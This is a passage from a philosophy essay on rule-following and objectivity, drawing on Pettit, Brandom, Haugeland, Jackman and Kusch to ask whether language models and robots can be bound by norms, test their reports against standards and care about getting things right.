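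So a participant can be wrong about what the practice requires even when the others currently agree with him. This is an advantage over any view that derives the norm from the group's present habits. The drawback is that if what is at stake is still open, there may be no way to say now which of two performances is correct.

Language models already affect many practices in this sense. Programmers build on code that a model has written, and other programmers find faults in it. People then assess the model's output and other contributions to the practice in light of one another, but that doesn't make the model accountable for its output. Doctors can also argue over a thermometer's reading, and the thermometer isn't accountable for it. A participant would at least have to respond to objections and raise some of its own, and on John Haugeland's view it would also have to care how things turn out.

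### How a rule becomes available

Unlike Brandom and Rouse, Philip Pettit starts from creatures that have no norms at all. In *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-Following* (2023), he imagines creatures like us who don't yet follow rules, and asks which ordinary human practices would lead them to do so. His account has three stages.

At first the creatures are only sensitive to patterns, like a pigeon that has learned to peck at triangular doors of any colour. Pettit grants that the pigeon believes a door is triangular, and he would say the same of a simple robot built to behave like it. But in his terms the property is represented in the pigeon and not *for* it, meaning that the pigeon can't attend to triangularity itself or try to get it right.

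Creatures who hunt as a group, however, have to think about a kind of animal and assume that their partners have the same kind in mind. Suppose they call animals of one kind "tigroos". They can now attend to the kind as well as to individual animals, but they still don't follow a rule for using the word. If one of them says "tigroo" and the other disagrees, they may give up the hunt. Like Wittgenstein's diarist writing "S", each has only her own inclination to go by, and since that inclination also determines what counts as a tigroo for her, she can't get it wrong.

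When a master teaches an apprentice, they have to assume that they are tracking the same kind of animal and that both can generally recognise it. If they disagree, they conclude that one of them has made a mistake and look for a cause, such as poor light, distance or colour-blindness. If no cause is obvious, they can ask others, because a hindrance is more likely to affect one observer than most of them. Teaching therefore gives them what was missing, a target that they know they can miss, and Pettit counts this as following a rule.

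Unlike in Kripke's solution, the majority's verdict here is usually *evidence* about the animal, and people defer to it in order to get the animal right. Pettit makes an exception for more or less arbitrary conventions, such as whether a telephone booth counts as a box, where the majority can't be wrong. He also admits that a lone individual could in principle discover her errors without other people, by noticing that her responses vary, working out what disturbs them and correcting for it, although he thinks this is unlikely.

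Following a rule does not require constant reflection. Pettit compares habitual rule-following to a cowboy who lets the cattle find their own way and steps in only when one strays. Someone who mistakes a pepper for a tomato out of habit can still be in control, provided that biting into it makes her think again.

Language models clearly respond to many patterns and use words for kinds, but it is doubtful that they reach the last stage, where Pettit's creatures defer for the sake of accuracy. Suppose a user insists that 68 + 57 is 115. A model that gives way to restore agreement is not deferring for that reason. It would behave much more like Pettit's creatures if it checked whether someone had misread a digit, found no mistake of its own and kept to 125. The evidence would be stronger still if the same model gave way to a user who had found a real mistake.

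### Conforming and being bound

*LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons* argues that language models as a whole conform to norms without being bound by them. Sambrotta (2026) sets out and defends this argument in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*. The "space of reasons" is the network of claims that support or exclude one another, and Brandom's followers hold that understanding a claim means navigating this network as a participant.

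Sambrotta argues that adults who correct a child treat her as having committed herself to something and as answerable for it, whereas developers who train a model adjust it to reproduce statistical patterns of words. Further training on human feedback adds correction of a sort, but in his view the norms the model learns remain statistical. He concludes that a chatbot only simulates assertion, even when it offers reasons, answers objections and retracts its earlier output.

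Sambrotta considers two ways a chatbot's outputs might still count as assertions. A chatbot might assert things on someone else's behalf, as a press officer does, but usually no identifiable person stands behind a given answer. Or its outputs might be early attempts at assertion, like a small child's. Sambrotta rejects this too, because he thinks the child partially grasps the right norms, whereas the model responds to norms of a different kind. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using Brandom's notion of scorekeeping. An algorithm can supply candidate moves, but only people decide what standing those moves have and keep score.

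The argument depends mainly on the claim that the model's norms remain statistical, and the way models learn isn't enough to establish that. A system will predict the next line of a proof better if it learns what follows from what, so it may learn some of the relations that Brandom cares about from the statistics of text. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, argue that features of his semantics fit how these models are designed and how they work. This doesn't make the models participants, because one can master what follows from what without ever undertaking a commitment, but it weakens the claim that they have learned only which words tend to occur together.

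Marchettoni (2025) also starts from Brandom but draws a more favourable conclusion. He thinks a system belongs in the space of reasons if it can back up its claims and demand the same of others, and that the complexity of its neural network is no obstacle. Sambrotta would reply that we can never tell from a system's output whether it has the status of a participant.

Adults treat a child as answerable for what she says long before she can defend any of it. If being treated this way is enough to make her answerable, we could make a chatbot answerable by treating it the same way, and some users already argue with chatbots as if they were. If it isn't enough, the child must become answerable through what she learns to do, such as keeping track of her claims and giving them up when they conflict. Whether an artificial system is answerable would then also depend on what it can do, though a few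 good answers wouldn't settle the matter.

Muhammad, in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, proposes a suitable standard by which people who give a reason can lose their entitlement to it if they also say something incompatible, and are bound afterwards by how they repair or withdraw the claim. He applies this to one short answer that the model Claude Sonnet gave about whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. One answer is very little evidence, because a withdrawal binds someone only if it affects what they say later. A withdrawal can affect later answers in the same conversation, because the earlier text is part of the model's input. In a new conversation without that text, the model may repeat the claim it has just withdrawn. A stored record of past conversations could help, but only if the model used it to restrict its later claims.

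### Human norms as pattern completion

The contrast between statistics and norms also rests on the assumption that human norms work differently. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, reject this assumption in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026). They model a person as having something like a language model in the brain, already trained on the language and products of a culture. The person decides what to do by completing a pattern, as if answering the question "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?"

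They use the model to explain five general facts about human norms. What is appropriate depends on the context, so people may shout outdoors but not in a cinema. Norms are largely arbitrary and differ between societies. People mostly follow them automatically, even when distracted. Norms can change quickly, and people maintain them with sanctions, which range from prison to a frown. In the model, norms that someone can state, such as laws, work through what the person currently has in mind, while norms that are hard to put into words, such as how close to stand to a stranger, are built into the network through experience.

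The main alternative is rational-choice theory, which explains norms by what people stand to gain or lose. Leibo and colleagues accept that incentives matter, but they argue that pattern completion can explain the same behaviour without specifying people's preferences in advance. Their case rests largely on this simplicity. Even if the model fits the five facts, it may not describe how brains produce normative behaviour.

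Still, if they are even roughly right, we have norms even though we work by completing patterns, so the fact that a language model works this way can't by itself disqualify it from having norms. It would not follow that language models have norms of their own, because the theory places norms in a society whose members sanction one another, and it assumes that such a society already exists. Its proponents acknowledge that they have less to say about how culture began or how individuals acquire it.

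A theory that explains why most people do something, and why they frown on those who don't, explains a regularity in behaviour and reactions, but Brandom's referee is a counterexample to treating this as an account of correctness. Leibo and colleagues treat rationality itself as adherence to a community's standards of justification, which vary between cultures and academic disciplines. If there is nothing more to being justified, a community whose standards endorse bad reasoning isn't making a mistake, though the account may still be a good description of how people learn to argue.

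### Machines that settle on names

Experiments show that artificial agents can develop much of a shared practice without anyone designing its content. In the late 1990s, Luc Steels and his colleagues built the Talking Heads, pairs of cameras that could turn towards coloured shapes on a whiteboard. Software agents took turns controlling the cameras and travelled over the internet between installations in different cities.

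The agents played a guessing game, a version of the naming game. The speaker picked a shape, found a feature that set it apart from the others, such as being on the left, and produced a word for that feature. The agents had been given no dictionary, so a speaker that had no word for the feature made one up. The hearer then guessed which shape the speaker meant. After a correct guess, both agents strengthened the link between the word and the feature they had used, and weakened competing links. After a wrong guess, the speaker pointed out the right shape, and the agents adjusted their links. By Steels's count, the first large run included about 400,000 games and produced some 8,000 words and 500 concepts, with a core vocabulary of around 100 words.

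A hearer in this game could pick the wrong shape, and the failure changed what it did in later games. It could also succeed through a misunderstanding. If the shape on the left was the only red one, the speaker might mean "left" and the hearer "red", and they would both record a success. Only a scene in which the two features did not pick out the same shape could reveal the difference, and some differences might remain after any number of games, as in the problem of plus and quus. The agents as a group could not be wrong about which word goes with being on the left, because whichever word they settled on was the right one.

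Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had language models play a simpler game. In the basic set-up, they repeatedly drew two agents at random from a population of 24. Each agent picked a letter from the same list of ten, and both gained points if the letters matched and lost points if they didn't. An agent's prompt contained these rules and a record of its last five or so interactions, but it didn't mention that the agent belonged to a larger population.

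Populations nevertheless settled on a single letter, usually after a few dozen interactions per agent, and did so even with as many as 200 agents. For some pairs of letters, individual agents with no history showed no preference, yet their populations settled on one letter much more often than the other. A large enough group of agents added to always choose a rival letter could overturn an established convention. The size needed varied between models, from a few per cent of the population to more than half.

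Fewer kinds of mistake were possible here than on the whiteboard. An agent could fail to match its partner, or misread its own record and pick a letter that had been losing. But the letters didn't stand for anything, so no letter was the wrong one, and the committed minorities changed the convention without exposing an error in it. The experimenters, not the agents, decided that mismatches were bad when they wrote the scoring into the prompt.

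This falls short of a social rule as Margaret Gilbert defines it. She requires members of a group to criticise those who deviate and to believe that they have a claim on one another's conformity. The agents in the letter game had no way of criticising each other. Researchers could let an agent complain to its partner or refuse to play with it again, and then test whether agents also object to unfair complaints. Such objections would be a first step from Brandom's regularity of punishment towards a practice in which agents can also challenge the punishments.

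### When everyone agrees

It does no harm in a game of arbitrary letters that a whole population can't be mistaken, but elsewhere this is a serious limit. John McDowell uses the community thesis's own argument against it. If whatever seems right to a solitary person is right, then whatever seems right to a community with nobody outside it is also right, and we can't talk about "right" in either case.

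Donna Summerfield replies that a solitary person has no distinction between seeming right and being right, whereas each member of a community does, because the others may disagree with her. This shows how Anna can be wrong when her neighbours are right, but not how she and all her neighbours can make the same mistake.

Brandom tries to avoid the problem by denying that the community's verdict settles what is correct. Each scorekeeper distinguishes what others take to be correct from what is correct, so Anna may conclude that everyone else is wrong about the bill, and she can admit that she might be wrong too. So the participants can make sense of the idea that everyone is wrong. But each of them has to use her own judgment to decide what is correct, and Brandom's account of scorekeeping doesn't explain what would make them all wrong. By contrast, Pettit's majority can be wrong about tigroos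 because its verdict is only evidence about actual animals.

On Haugeland's account, a whole community can be wrong because the objects its practice deals with can resist it. In a town where nobody carries when adding, everyone would give 115 as the sum of 68 and 57. A language model that learned from the town's writing would give the same answer, and so would all its copies. A defender of the community thesis could say that "+" has a different meaning there, which is hard to refute while the townspeople only recite sums to each other. But if they order 115 bricks to build two walls, one of 68 bricks and one of 57, they will be ten bricks short although they all agree on the sum.

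## How objects can prove a whole practice wrong

The town that never carries when adding has 115 bricks. After building the wall of 68, the townspeople have 47 left for a wall that needs 57. If they add 68 and 47 to check, they get 105, because they don't carry here either. By their arithmetic, ten bricks have vanished. The shortage therefore counts against their way of adding only if they already believe that bricks don't vanish, and believe it firmly enough to look for another explanation.

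Rouse allowed that everyone in a practice may be wrong about what it requires, but left open how they could find out. The American philosopher John Haugeland gave an answer in "Truth and Rule-Following", the closing essay of his book *Having Thought* (1998). He argued that they can test their reports against one another if they have firm standards for what the things they report on can be like.

### Done properly and still wrong

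For Haugeland, a report is about an object in the full sense only if someone can make the report properly, in the way that everyone in the practice accepts, and still get the object wrong. He says an account of objectivity has a "fatal flaw" if it can't make sense of everyone being consistently wrong about something.

Greetings and dance steps don't meet this requirement. Haugeland calls them instituted phenomena, which are whatever the community's accepted performances make them. A newcomer to a village may mistake a greeting, such as a raised hand, for a farewell, but if all the villagers took it for a farewell, it would be one. The same is true of the letter that a population of language models settled on. A constituted phenomenon, by contrast, can show even accepted performances to be wrong. Haugeland's favourite example is chess, but he cares most about the objects of science.

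Temple (2017), in *Answering Dreyfus's Challenge*, places this distinction in a longer argument. Hume explained thinking by natural laws, and Kant replied that thought is also subject to norms of reason. Brandom and other recent pragmatists trace those norms to social practice. Haugeland replies that social practice gives us only propriety, which means doing things as the community does them, and that thought also needs a separate norm of correctness about objects. Temple takes Brandom to hold that a person can't get a judgement wrong if they follow all the community's norms for it. This reading is hard to reconcile with Brandom's scorekeepers, who may conclude that everybody else is mistaken.

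Henry Jackman's *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution*, which is both a sympathetic account of Haugeland's theory and an attack on it, explains why the ability to recognise things can't account for error without standards. Suppose someone says "deer" when she sees a deer and also when she sees a distant cow. We want to call the second response a mistake, but as with Anna when she never carried, her responses fit another meaning equally well, "deer or distant cow". Some philosophers have tried to pick out a privileged set of responses that fix what the word means, but *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* reports a growing consensus that such theories still can't make sense of some errors that seem plainly possible. Appealing to her neighbours' responses doesn't help if they call distant cows deer too.

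### Two kinds of skill

Haugeland's solution is to add another kind of skill. Mundane skills are the abilities to recognise and handle things in a domain. In chess, they include telling a rook from a bishop, seeing whether a line of squares is diagonal, and moving a piece without knocking over its neighbours.

A domain also has constitutive standards, which determine what its things are and what can happen to them. A rook, for instance, is a piece that moves along ranks and files. These standards include more than the rules for players. No rule of poker forbids cards from turning over by themselves or announcing their values, but nobody could play poker with cards like that.

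A constitutive skill is the ability to tell whether what happens in the domain accords with the domain's standards. If a rook slides diagonally, a player with only mundane skills might take it for an oddly shaped bishop, or notice a rook moving in an unusual way. A player with the constitutive skill sees both that the piece is a rook and that rooks can't move that way.

A constitutive skill is a kind of know-how. Temple gives the example of a seven-year-old who can correct a younger child's grammar but could not state the rule. Someone could also recite the rules of chess and still miss an illegal move in front of her. So to find out whether an artificial system has a constitutive skill, we have to see whether it notices breaches of the standards, rather than look for a list of them in its program.

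The two kinds of skill depend on each other. A player who couldn't recognise a rook would have nothing to check against the standard for rooks, and without that standard there would be no rooks for her to recognise. Temple nevertheless credits other animals with simpler mundane skills, which don't give them objects in Haugeland's sense. Two of an animal's skills may prompt it to do different things, and it may hesitate or follow one of them, but on Temple's reading it never registers that they conflict. A chimpanzee also doesn't need a constitutive skill to punish another for breaking the group's norms. That conflict is between two chimpanzees, whereas Haugeland wants to explain how one creature can find a conflict between two of its own results.

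### What the standards rule out

Haugeland distinguishes what is conceivable in a domain from what is possible there. Something is conceivable if the participants could recognise it happening, and possible only if it would also accord with the domain's standards. An illegal chess move is conceivable but impossible in this sense, because pushing a piece to a forbidden square doesn't count as a move in chess.

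He uses "excluded zone" for everything that is conceivable but not possible. The zone has to contain something, and nothing in it may occur. The first condition matters because a standard can't serve as a check if nobody could notice a breach. Suppose the town held that bricks vanish only when no one could ever discover the loss. No shortage could conflict with that standard, so none could make the town look for a mistake in its sums.

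People take a risk when they hold to a standard that they could notice being broken. Chess players can keep this risk small by refusing to let anyone move a rook diagonally. But scientists who hold that planets move in a certain way depend on the planets actually moving that way, because they can't stop a planet from leaving its orbit.

Haugeland therefore distinguishes two kinds of finding. A player may discover that her rook is indefensible. But someone first had to find that there is a playable game in which rooks can be indefensible, and Haugeland calls this disclosure. Disclosure can fail, since standards that look promising may prove impossible to apply to anything.

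### How a test works

Haugeland defines a test as a confrontation between the results of two or more mundane skills and at least one constitutive skill. We can follow it step by step with the distant cow:

1. A hiker looks across a valley and reports a deer.
2. She walks over, keeping the animal in sight, and reports a cow.
3. Taken by themselves, these two results do not conflict. She could record a deer at noon and a cow at half past.
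4. Her constitutive skill supplies the conflict. Deer don't turn into cows, so she can't have been right both times.
5. She looks for the result to give up. The animal moos, it has an udder, and a farmer is calling it in for milking. If she keeps the report of a deer, she has to reject all of this, so she gives up the deer.

In the last step, Haugeland writes, the phenomena "lock arms" and "gang up" on the isolated report. He means that the standards connect many results, so that accepting one means rejecting many others. Without the standard that an animal stays the same kind of animal, the moo at half past twelve would have no bearing on what the hiker saw at noon.

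The results have to come from skills that don't share a fault, so a simple majority among reports is not enough. Someone who glanced a hundred times from the same side of the valley could take the cow for a deer every time. The townspeople could easily run into the same problem if they checked their sum by subtracting 57 from 115. People who never carry may well make the matching mistake in subtraction, where they borrow a ten and forget to take it off the next column. They would then get 68, the number they started with, and the check would seem to confirm the sum. Counting the bricks one by one exposes the error because it doesn't use columns.

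A test also requires skills that people don't revise too easily. If the hiker decided on the spot that some deer do turn into cows, she could keep both her reports and would have found no mistake. Haugeland calls testing "a farce" when people revise their skills casually at the first sign of trouble. He thinks a commitment by whoever applies the standards holds them in place.

Haugeland can now define an object as something that mundane skills can reach and that settles whether reports about it are correct, independently of any particular report and of what everyone agrees. The cow is an object in this sense. If a whole village had always taken the cows across the valley for deer, and had taught its children to do the same, its reports would have been proper by the village's standards but still wrong, even before a villager walked over and discovered the error.

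### The mug in the cupboard

A robot with a camera and a touch-sensitive gripper works in a kitchen that contains only one mug. At nine o'clock, the robot uses its camera and reports that the mug is in the cupboard. At ten past, its gripper closes on the mug on the table. The robot has watched the room throughout, and nobody has moved anything.

The simplest robot would store both readings with their times, and the two records would be consistent. A more capable one could learn to predict its readings. It might find that a camera reading of "mug in cupboard" is followed, one time in five, by a touch reading of "mug on table". The touch reading would then be mildly surprising, and the robot could adjust its estimates. But it wouldn't have found a mistake, because the camera did produce that reading at nine o'clock, which is all that predicting readings requires.

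To find a mistake, the robot has to treat the reading as a report about the mug. In an earlier essay, "Objective Perception", Haugeland separates recognising something from merely responding to it. We can equally describe the camera's output as a response to the mug, to the light it reflects, or to a pattern on the camera's sensor, but the output can be wrong only as a report about a particular one of these. The touch reading involves no light, so if both readings concern the same thing, that thing is the mug.

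The robot also needs a constitutive standard, that a mug is in one place at a time and stays there until something moves it, and it must be able to notice when its results violate this standard. When they do, it must look for the cause. The lens may have been smeared, the gripper may have closed on a sugar bowl, or there may be a second mug. Suppose the robot returns to the cupboard, looks from closer up, and finds a white jug.

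What the robot does with its nine o'clock report shows whether it has recognised an error. If it only keeps its map up to date, it will replace "cupboard" with "table". It would do the same if someone had carried the mug across the room, so the replacement doesn't show that it has found an error. If it treats the report as mistaken, it will conclude that the mug was *never* in the cupboard and stop looking for whoever moved it. It will also correct anything it inferred from the report, such as its record of which shelf is free, and rely less on its camera in dim cupboards from then on. A robot that does all this when the camera was wrong, but not when someone has moved the mug, is revising its report because the report was wrong.

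### Whether a probabilistic model already does this

An engineer could reply that robots with good probabilistic models already work this way. Take a model in which the mug cannot move by itself, and in which the cupboard and the table are equally likely to begin with. On invented figures, the camera reports a mug in the cupboard 90 per cent of the time when the mug is there, and 20 per cent of the time when it is on the table. The gripper reports a mug on the table 95 per cent of the time when it is there and 2 per cent of the time when it isn't. The two hypotheses then have these weights:

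mug in the cupboard: 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.009

mug on the table: 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.095

After the camera's report alone, the probability that the mug is in the cupboard is 0.82. After the gripper's report, the probability that it is on the table is 0.095 ÷ (0.009 + 0.095), or about 0.91. Because the mug can't have moved, 0.91 is also the probability that the nine o'clock report was false.

This reply is largely right. The model represents the mug as well as the readings, and it gives a high probability to a mistake at nine o'clock. The hiker is probably not certain about her deer either. But the model's result depends on the constraint that mugs don't move by themselves. Suppose the model instead allows a probability of 0.001 that the mug changes places unaided between the two readings. The explanation on which both reports were true and the mug jumped then gets about 0.4 per cent. If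 the allowance is 0.3, that explanation gets about 64 per cent, and the robot will most probably conclude that neither sensor was at fault, which is a numerical version of Haugeland's farce.

The constraint can also be too strong. The cupboard might have a hatch at the back, through which mugs sometimes slide onto the table. If the model gives this a probability of zero, no evidence can raise it, because updating multiplies the old probability and zero times anything is zero. The robot will treat every such sighting as a camera error, however many there are, whereas Haugeland's practitioners can eventually come to suspect the standard itself.

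An engineer can avoid this too. The robot could keep two models, one in which mugs stay put and one in which they disappear from this particular cupboard, and rely more on the second as discrepancies accumulate. It might even have learned from experience that mugs stay put, in which case its standard would reflect regularities in its surroundings without a designer having written it in. So using probabilities does not in itself prevent a system from carrying out Haugeland's test. The system needs a standard that it keeps after a single conflict but can abandon if the conflict persists.

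Haugeland would probably object that such a robot only *expects* mugs to stay put, whereas a practitioner insists on it. The difference shows partly in behaviour. A system that merely expects something can respond to a surprise by just adjusting a number in its model, while one that insists goes back to the cupboard to find out what went wrong. But a robot could also go back to the cupboard because it chooses whichever action would give it the most information, and its behaviour would then look the same. Any remaining difference lies in the commitment behind the standard.

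Language models have a particular difficulty with the test. If a story puts the mug in the cupboard on one page and on the table on the next, a good text predictor may continue without addressing the conflict, since authors make such slips. A model could treat the two sentences as claims about one mug and try to determine which is wrong, and many models will do so if a user asks. It is harder to get results that don't share a fault. A model that learned both addition and subtraction from the town's writing is no better able than the town to detect an error that affects both.

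### Standards that cannot be mistaken

Jackman thinks Haugeland is right to bring general beliefs such as "deer don't turn into cows" into the account of error, but he objects that Haugeland gives them a privilege they don't deserve. According to Haugeland, mundane results can be incompatible with each other but never with a constitutive finding. So the hiker's reports can turn out to be wrong in light of the standard, but not the other way around.

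Haugeland lets people change their standards, but he says that to do so "is to change the game itself". That is true of chess. If we agreed to let rooks move diagonally, we would be playing a new game, not discovering that we had been mistaken about rooks. Jackman compares this to Poincaré's view of geometry, on which the axioms define what points and lines are. No one could then discover that the axioms are false of points and lines, because anything that didn't satisfy them wouldn't be a point or a line. If all constitutive standards work like this, they are true by definition, so they can't turn out to be wrong, though they can become useless.

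An example from Hilary Putnam makes this hard to accept. Suppose we discovered that everything we have ever called a cat was a robot. Our standards require a cat to be an animal, so nothing has ever met them. On Haugeland's account, as Jackman reads it, we would have to say that there are no cats and never were. Haugeland does write that objects which fail to fit their standards "annihilate themselves as what they are". Yet it seems more natural to say that cats exist and are machines. Similarly, when people learned that lilies are not a single natural kind, nobody concluded that there were no lilies.

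The objection carries over to science. Jackman suggests that Einstein may have placed action at a distance in the excluded zone for physical objects. A physicist who finds an instance thinks she has learned something surprising about physical objects, and doesn't conclude that they aren't physical. Haugeland also endorses Thomas Kuhn's remark that scientists with competing paradigms work "in different worlds", because he thinks that different standards constitute different objects. But the Aristotelians' standards fit nothing. If their terms were about objects that only those standards could constitute, then they had never been talking about stones, and so they weren't wrong about how stones fall.

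Beliefs raise a further problem, because Haugeland treats rationality as a constitutive standard for them. An inconsistent set of beliefs would then be as impossible as an illegal chess move. As Jackman points out, it doesn't help to say that such sets are conceivable but not strictly possible, since nearly everyone has one.

Jackman instead reads the excluded zone as what we currently *take* to be impossible. If something turns up there, we may have misjudged what is possible, and we can correct the standard as we correct a report. On his view, the world determines whether both kinds of skill are correct. People disagree about the cats, and Jackman notes that the philosopher Jerrold Katz reached much the same conclusion about them as Haugeland's account requires. The scientific cases depend less on how we use one word. Jackman seems right that someone trying to find out how the world works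 can be wrong about what is possible in it.

### Who decides that a standard has been breached

Martin Kusch, who defended the strictest version of the community thesis, doubts that objects can correct anyone without a community to decide what counts as a correction. His criticism of Haugeland is the opposite of that made by Jackman, who wants the world to have more influence over the standards.

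His discussion of a Rubik's Cube illustrates the difficulty. A woman alone in a room sees three faces of the cube, each a single colour, and takes it to be solved. Then she turns it round and finds mixed colours on the other side. She seems to have discovered her mistake by looking at the cube, without anyone else's help. Kusch replies that the case seems clear only because we assume her rule is settled. Like the woman who resolved never to work on Sundays, she decides for herself while she is alone whether every face must have a single colour or a pattern would do, whether she may use a book, and whether the number of moves is limited.

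The same reasoning threatens Haugeland's constitutive skills. Anyone who applies a standard to a new case has to judge what it rules out. Suppose the mug has broken, and its handle is in the cupboard while the rest is on the table. The standard that mugs are in one place at a time doesn't settle whether the mug is now in two places. If the community settles this, it also settles whether the excluded zone is still empty. Constituted phenomena would then depend on accepted performances after all, though less directly than greetings do.

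Kusch's argument shows that standards leave some cases open, and that people often settle these together. It is less convincing where a standard already clearly applies. The woman may be free to count a pattern as a solution, but if she was trying for single colours, the cube doesn't have them. The town may likewise decide that a finished second wall takes 57 bricks, but deciding this doesn't give it 57 bricks. It could keep changing what counts as a finished wall so that it never fell short, but then it would be revising its standards casually. Kusch might answer that the community also decides which revisions are casual. Perhaps it does, but the second wall is still ten bricks short of the one the town set out to build.

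### Repairing a skill or giving up the game

Haugeland's remarks on repair contain the best reply to Jackman. He explicitly denies that constitutive skills are immune to revision, and stresses that in empirical inquiry, unlike in games, both mundane and constitutive skills may need repair. When results conflict, people usually discard one of them. If the same conflict recurs, they may improve a mundane skill, for example by learning to tell distant cows from deer. If that fails too, they may have to change the constitutive skill, and sometimes several skills together, which looks like a revolution to those who live through it. When no repair works, they give up the domain.

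Haugeland compares this to the way holists about knowledge trade off one belief against another. Jackman objects to the comparison because holists put all beliefs on the same footing. Otto Neurath, a philosopher of science, compared our beliefs to a ship that sailors have to rebuild at sea, plank by plank. On Jackman's reading, Haugeland's ship has core planks that no one can replace, so when they rot, the crew has to jump onto another ship.

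But Temple reads Haugeland as saying that people are committed not only to their current standards but also to there being a truth of the matter. This second commitment guides them when they repair or abandon particular standards, so it carries over from one set of standards to the next. Applied to the cats, this means that people who find out the cats are machines will give up one standard, because the things they were already dealing with didn't meet it, but will keep nearly everything else. They will still recognise each cat, call it by name, and hold that it is in one place at a time and is the same cat as yesterday. In Haugeland's phrase, objects annihilate themselves only "as what they are". On a generous reading, something was always on the sofa, though it was never an animal, and the new standards describe it better.

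Anyone who gives this defence concedes a good deal to Jackman. If the new standards describe the same things better, it is hard to deny that the old ones described them wrongly. But the account of testing can still be right. A test requires people to hold a standard firmly for long enough to find the mistaken report. The standard doesn't have to be true by definition, and people can hold a false one just as firmly. Haugeland seems to have assumed that scientific standards are true by definition, but that holds only for the rules of games, because there are no facts about rooks that the rules of chess could get wrong.

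Haugeland counted giving up a failed theory as part of intelligence. In *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, an interview with Pagondiotis, he said that a thinker's responsibility involves abandoning a theory that does not comply with observation. Temple applies the idea well beyond laboratories. A cook who tries several ways of making hash browns, and drops the accepted method when another makes them crisper, is testing the practice as well as his own performance.

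The robot in the kitchen with the hatch would have to do something similar. For weeks its camera and gripper give conflicting readings of the same cupboard, even after it cleans the lens and recalibrates the gripper. Finally it puts the mug in the cupboard and watches it slide out at the back. It keeps the standard that a mug is in one place at a time, but gives up the standard that a mug in a closed cupboard stays there. It can also restore some old reports that it had wrongly withdrawn.

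Haugeland gives no rule for how many failures should pass before someone blames the standard instead of the reports. Scientists disagree about this in actual cases, and there may be no general rule. But something has to determine when the robot starts to blame the standard. If an engineer has set a fixed number of failures, the robot may find real mistakes in its reports and even in its standards, but the engineer has decided how long it should keep a standard that seems to be failing.

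## Whether a standard must matter to the one who applies it

A number set by an engineer may keep the kitchen robot's standards fixed, but Haugeland's practitioners rely on commitment to keep theirs fixed. His reasons for requiring commitment don't all support the same kind.

A bookkeeper in a small shop finds one evening that the cash drawer holds £90 less than the ledger shows. She assumes that money doesn't leave the drawer without a transaction, so the ledger must contain a mistake. She knows that a difference divisible by nine often comes from swapped digits, and after half an hour she finds a £450 sale entered as £540. She could instead have added a line reading "sundries, £90" and gone home. If she did that every evening, the ledger would always match the drawer, and comparing them would never reveal an error.

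Haugeland called this kind of testing a farce. He applied the point to scientific laws in a late essay, "Two Dogmas of Rationalism". As Pedersen explains in *Giving a Damn*, a review of the collection in which the essay appeared, Haugeland held that to take something as a law is to insist that results fit it. If a result doesn't fit, a scientist should first suspect a bad experimental set-up or a slip in the calculation. Haugeland suggested that when we call something necessary, we are partly taking a stand and not only describing the world.

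### What commitment could be

On the least demanding reading, commitment is a stable disposition to keep to the standard. The bookkeeper has this disposition if she would also look for the £90 when she is tired, when nobody will check the ledger, and when the owner pays a bonus for finishing early. But the disposition must have limits, because if the drawer came up short every night and every entry was right, she ought eventually to look for a hole at the back of the drawer.

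Bennett Helm, a contributor to the collection, thinks commitment also requires being answerable to other people. He imagines someone who makes up new rules for chess, which changes what the pieces are, and then claims her moves are correct by the rules she has committed herself to. The bookkeeper could announce that in her system a shortage below £100 isn't a shortage. According to Pedersen, Helm concludes that objective truth requires commitment to a community whose members hold one another responsible for what they believe. On this view, the bookkeeper can't escape the owner's criticism by saying she keeps a different kind of books.

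Helm is right that a private commitment is easy to adjust, but a bookkeeper who changes her standard whenever it becomes inconvenient already lacks the stable disposition. Other people help mainly by noticing when she has let a standard slip without realising it. They can't replace the disposition, because a whole shop could agree to write "sundries" every night.

Haugeland wanted commitment to involve a personal stake. In "Understanding Natural Language" (1979), he wrote that "the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn". He argued that only a being that cares about who it is, as something that lasts, can care about folly, guilt or achievement, or really read a story. He later stressed that scientists' commitment is also personal, because a scientist who gives up a failed discipline loses part of what made her who she was.

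The argument about testing shows that the bookkeeper has to keep looking for the £90, but she might do so out of habit. We would need a separate argument to show that a stake is necessary too.

### Giving a damn

Lemelin (2025), in *Haugeland's understanding*, tries to supply one and applies it to language models. He first grants that they can do much of what Haugeland asked for in 1979. Haugeland described several ways that making sense of a sentence depends on a larger whole. A chess move makes sense only relative to the rules and the earlier moves. In "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet", a reader needs common sense to know that "it" is the raincoat. A reader of a detective story has to keep several possible plots in mind, because the plot determines which words she should have read carefully. Lemelin thinks that current models appear to meet all these conditions.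 When ChatGPT was given the raincoat sentence, it correctly said that "it" was the raincoat and explained why the bathtub would make less sense.

Haugeland's last condition concerns the reader rather than the text. Lemelin explains it with Martin Heidegger's notion of care, according to which people make sense of things in light of a past they inherited, a present they are absorbed in, and a future in which they might succeed or fail at being someone. In Lemelin's view, caring changes the nature of a person's other abilities rather than just adding one more.

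His example is a biologist who studies cell division. She follows the standards of her field, repeats experiments that don't replicate, and reports her results clearly. But she also has to be ready to find that the field's whole framework is mistaken. Haugeland described this readiness as holding oneself free to take a commitment back, and he called that freedom a burden because nobody should use it casually. Lemelin stresses that the "death" Haugeland took over from Heidegger is the collapse of a way of living and making sense of things, so the biologist isn't risking her survival.

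Lemelin concludes that language models have no world that could collapse in this way, and calls their condition "constitutive indifference". This conclusion is much less well supported than his account of caring. He accepts that a model's outputs are often indistinguishable from a person's and show no sign of a principled limit, so he can't infer indifference from a failure to parse a text. He cites a lawsuit in which a mother blames a chatbot for her son's suicide, but even if she is right, this doesn't show that the chatbot was unable to care, because a person who is able to care can also say terrible things. Haugeland was more cautious, writing that machines lacked a personality "at present".

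Lemelin does describe well how the consequences of failure differ. The biologist can't carry on with her career as before once she discovers that her framework is mistaken, whereas a language model can help refute a theory in one conversation and start the next unaffected. This difference depends on how developers currently deploy models, and a lasting memory might change it. Researchers can also investigate it without first settling whether the model cares.

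### Reckoning and judgment

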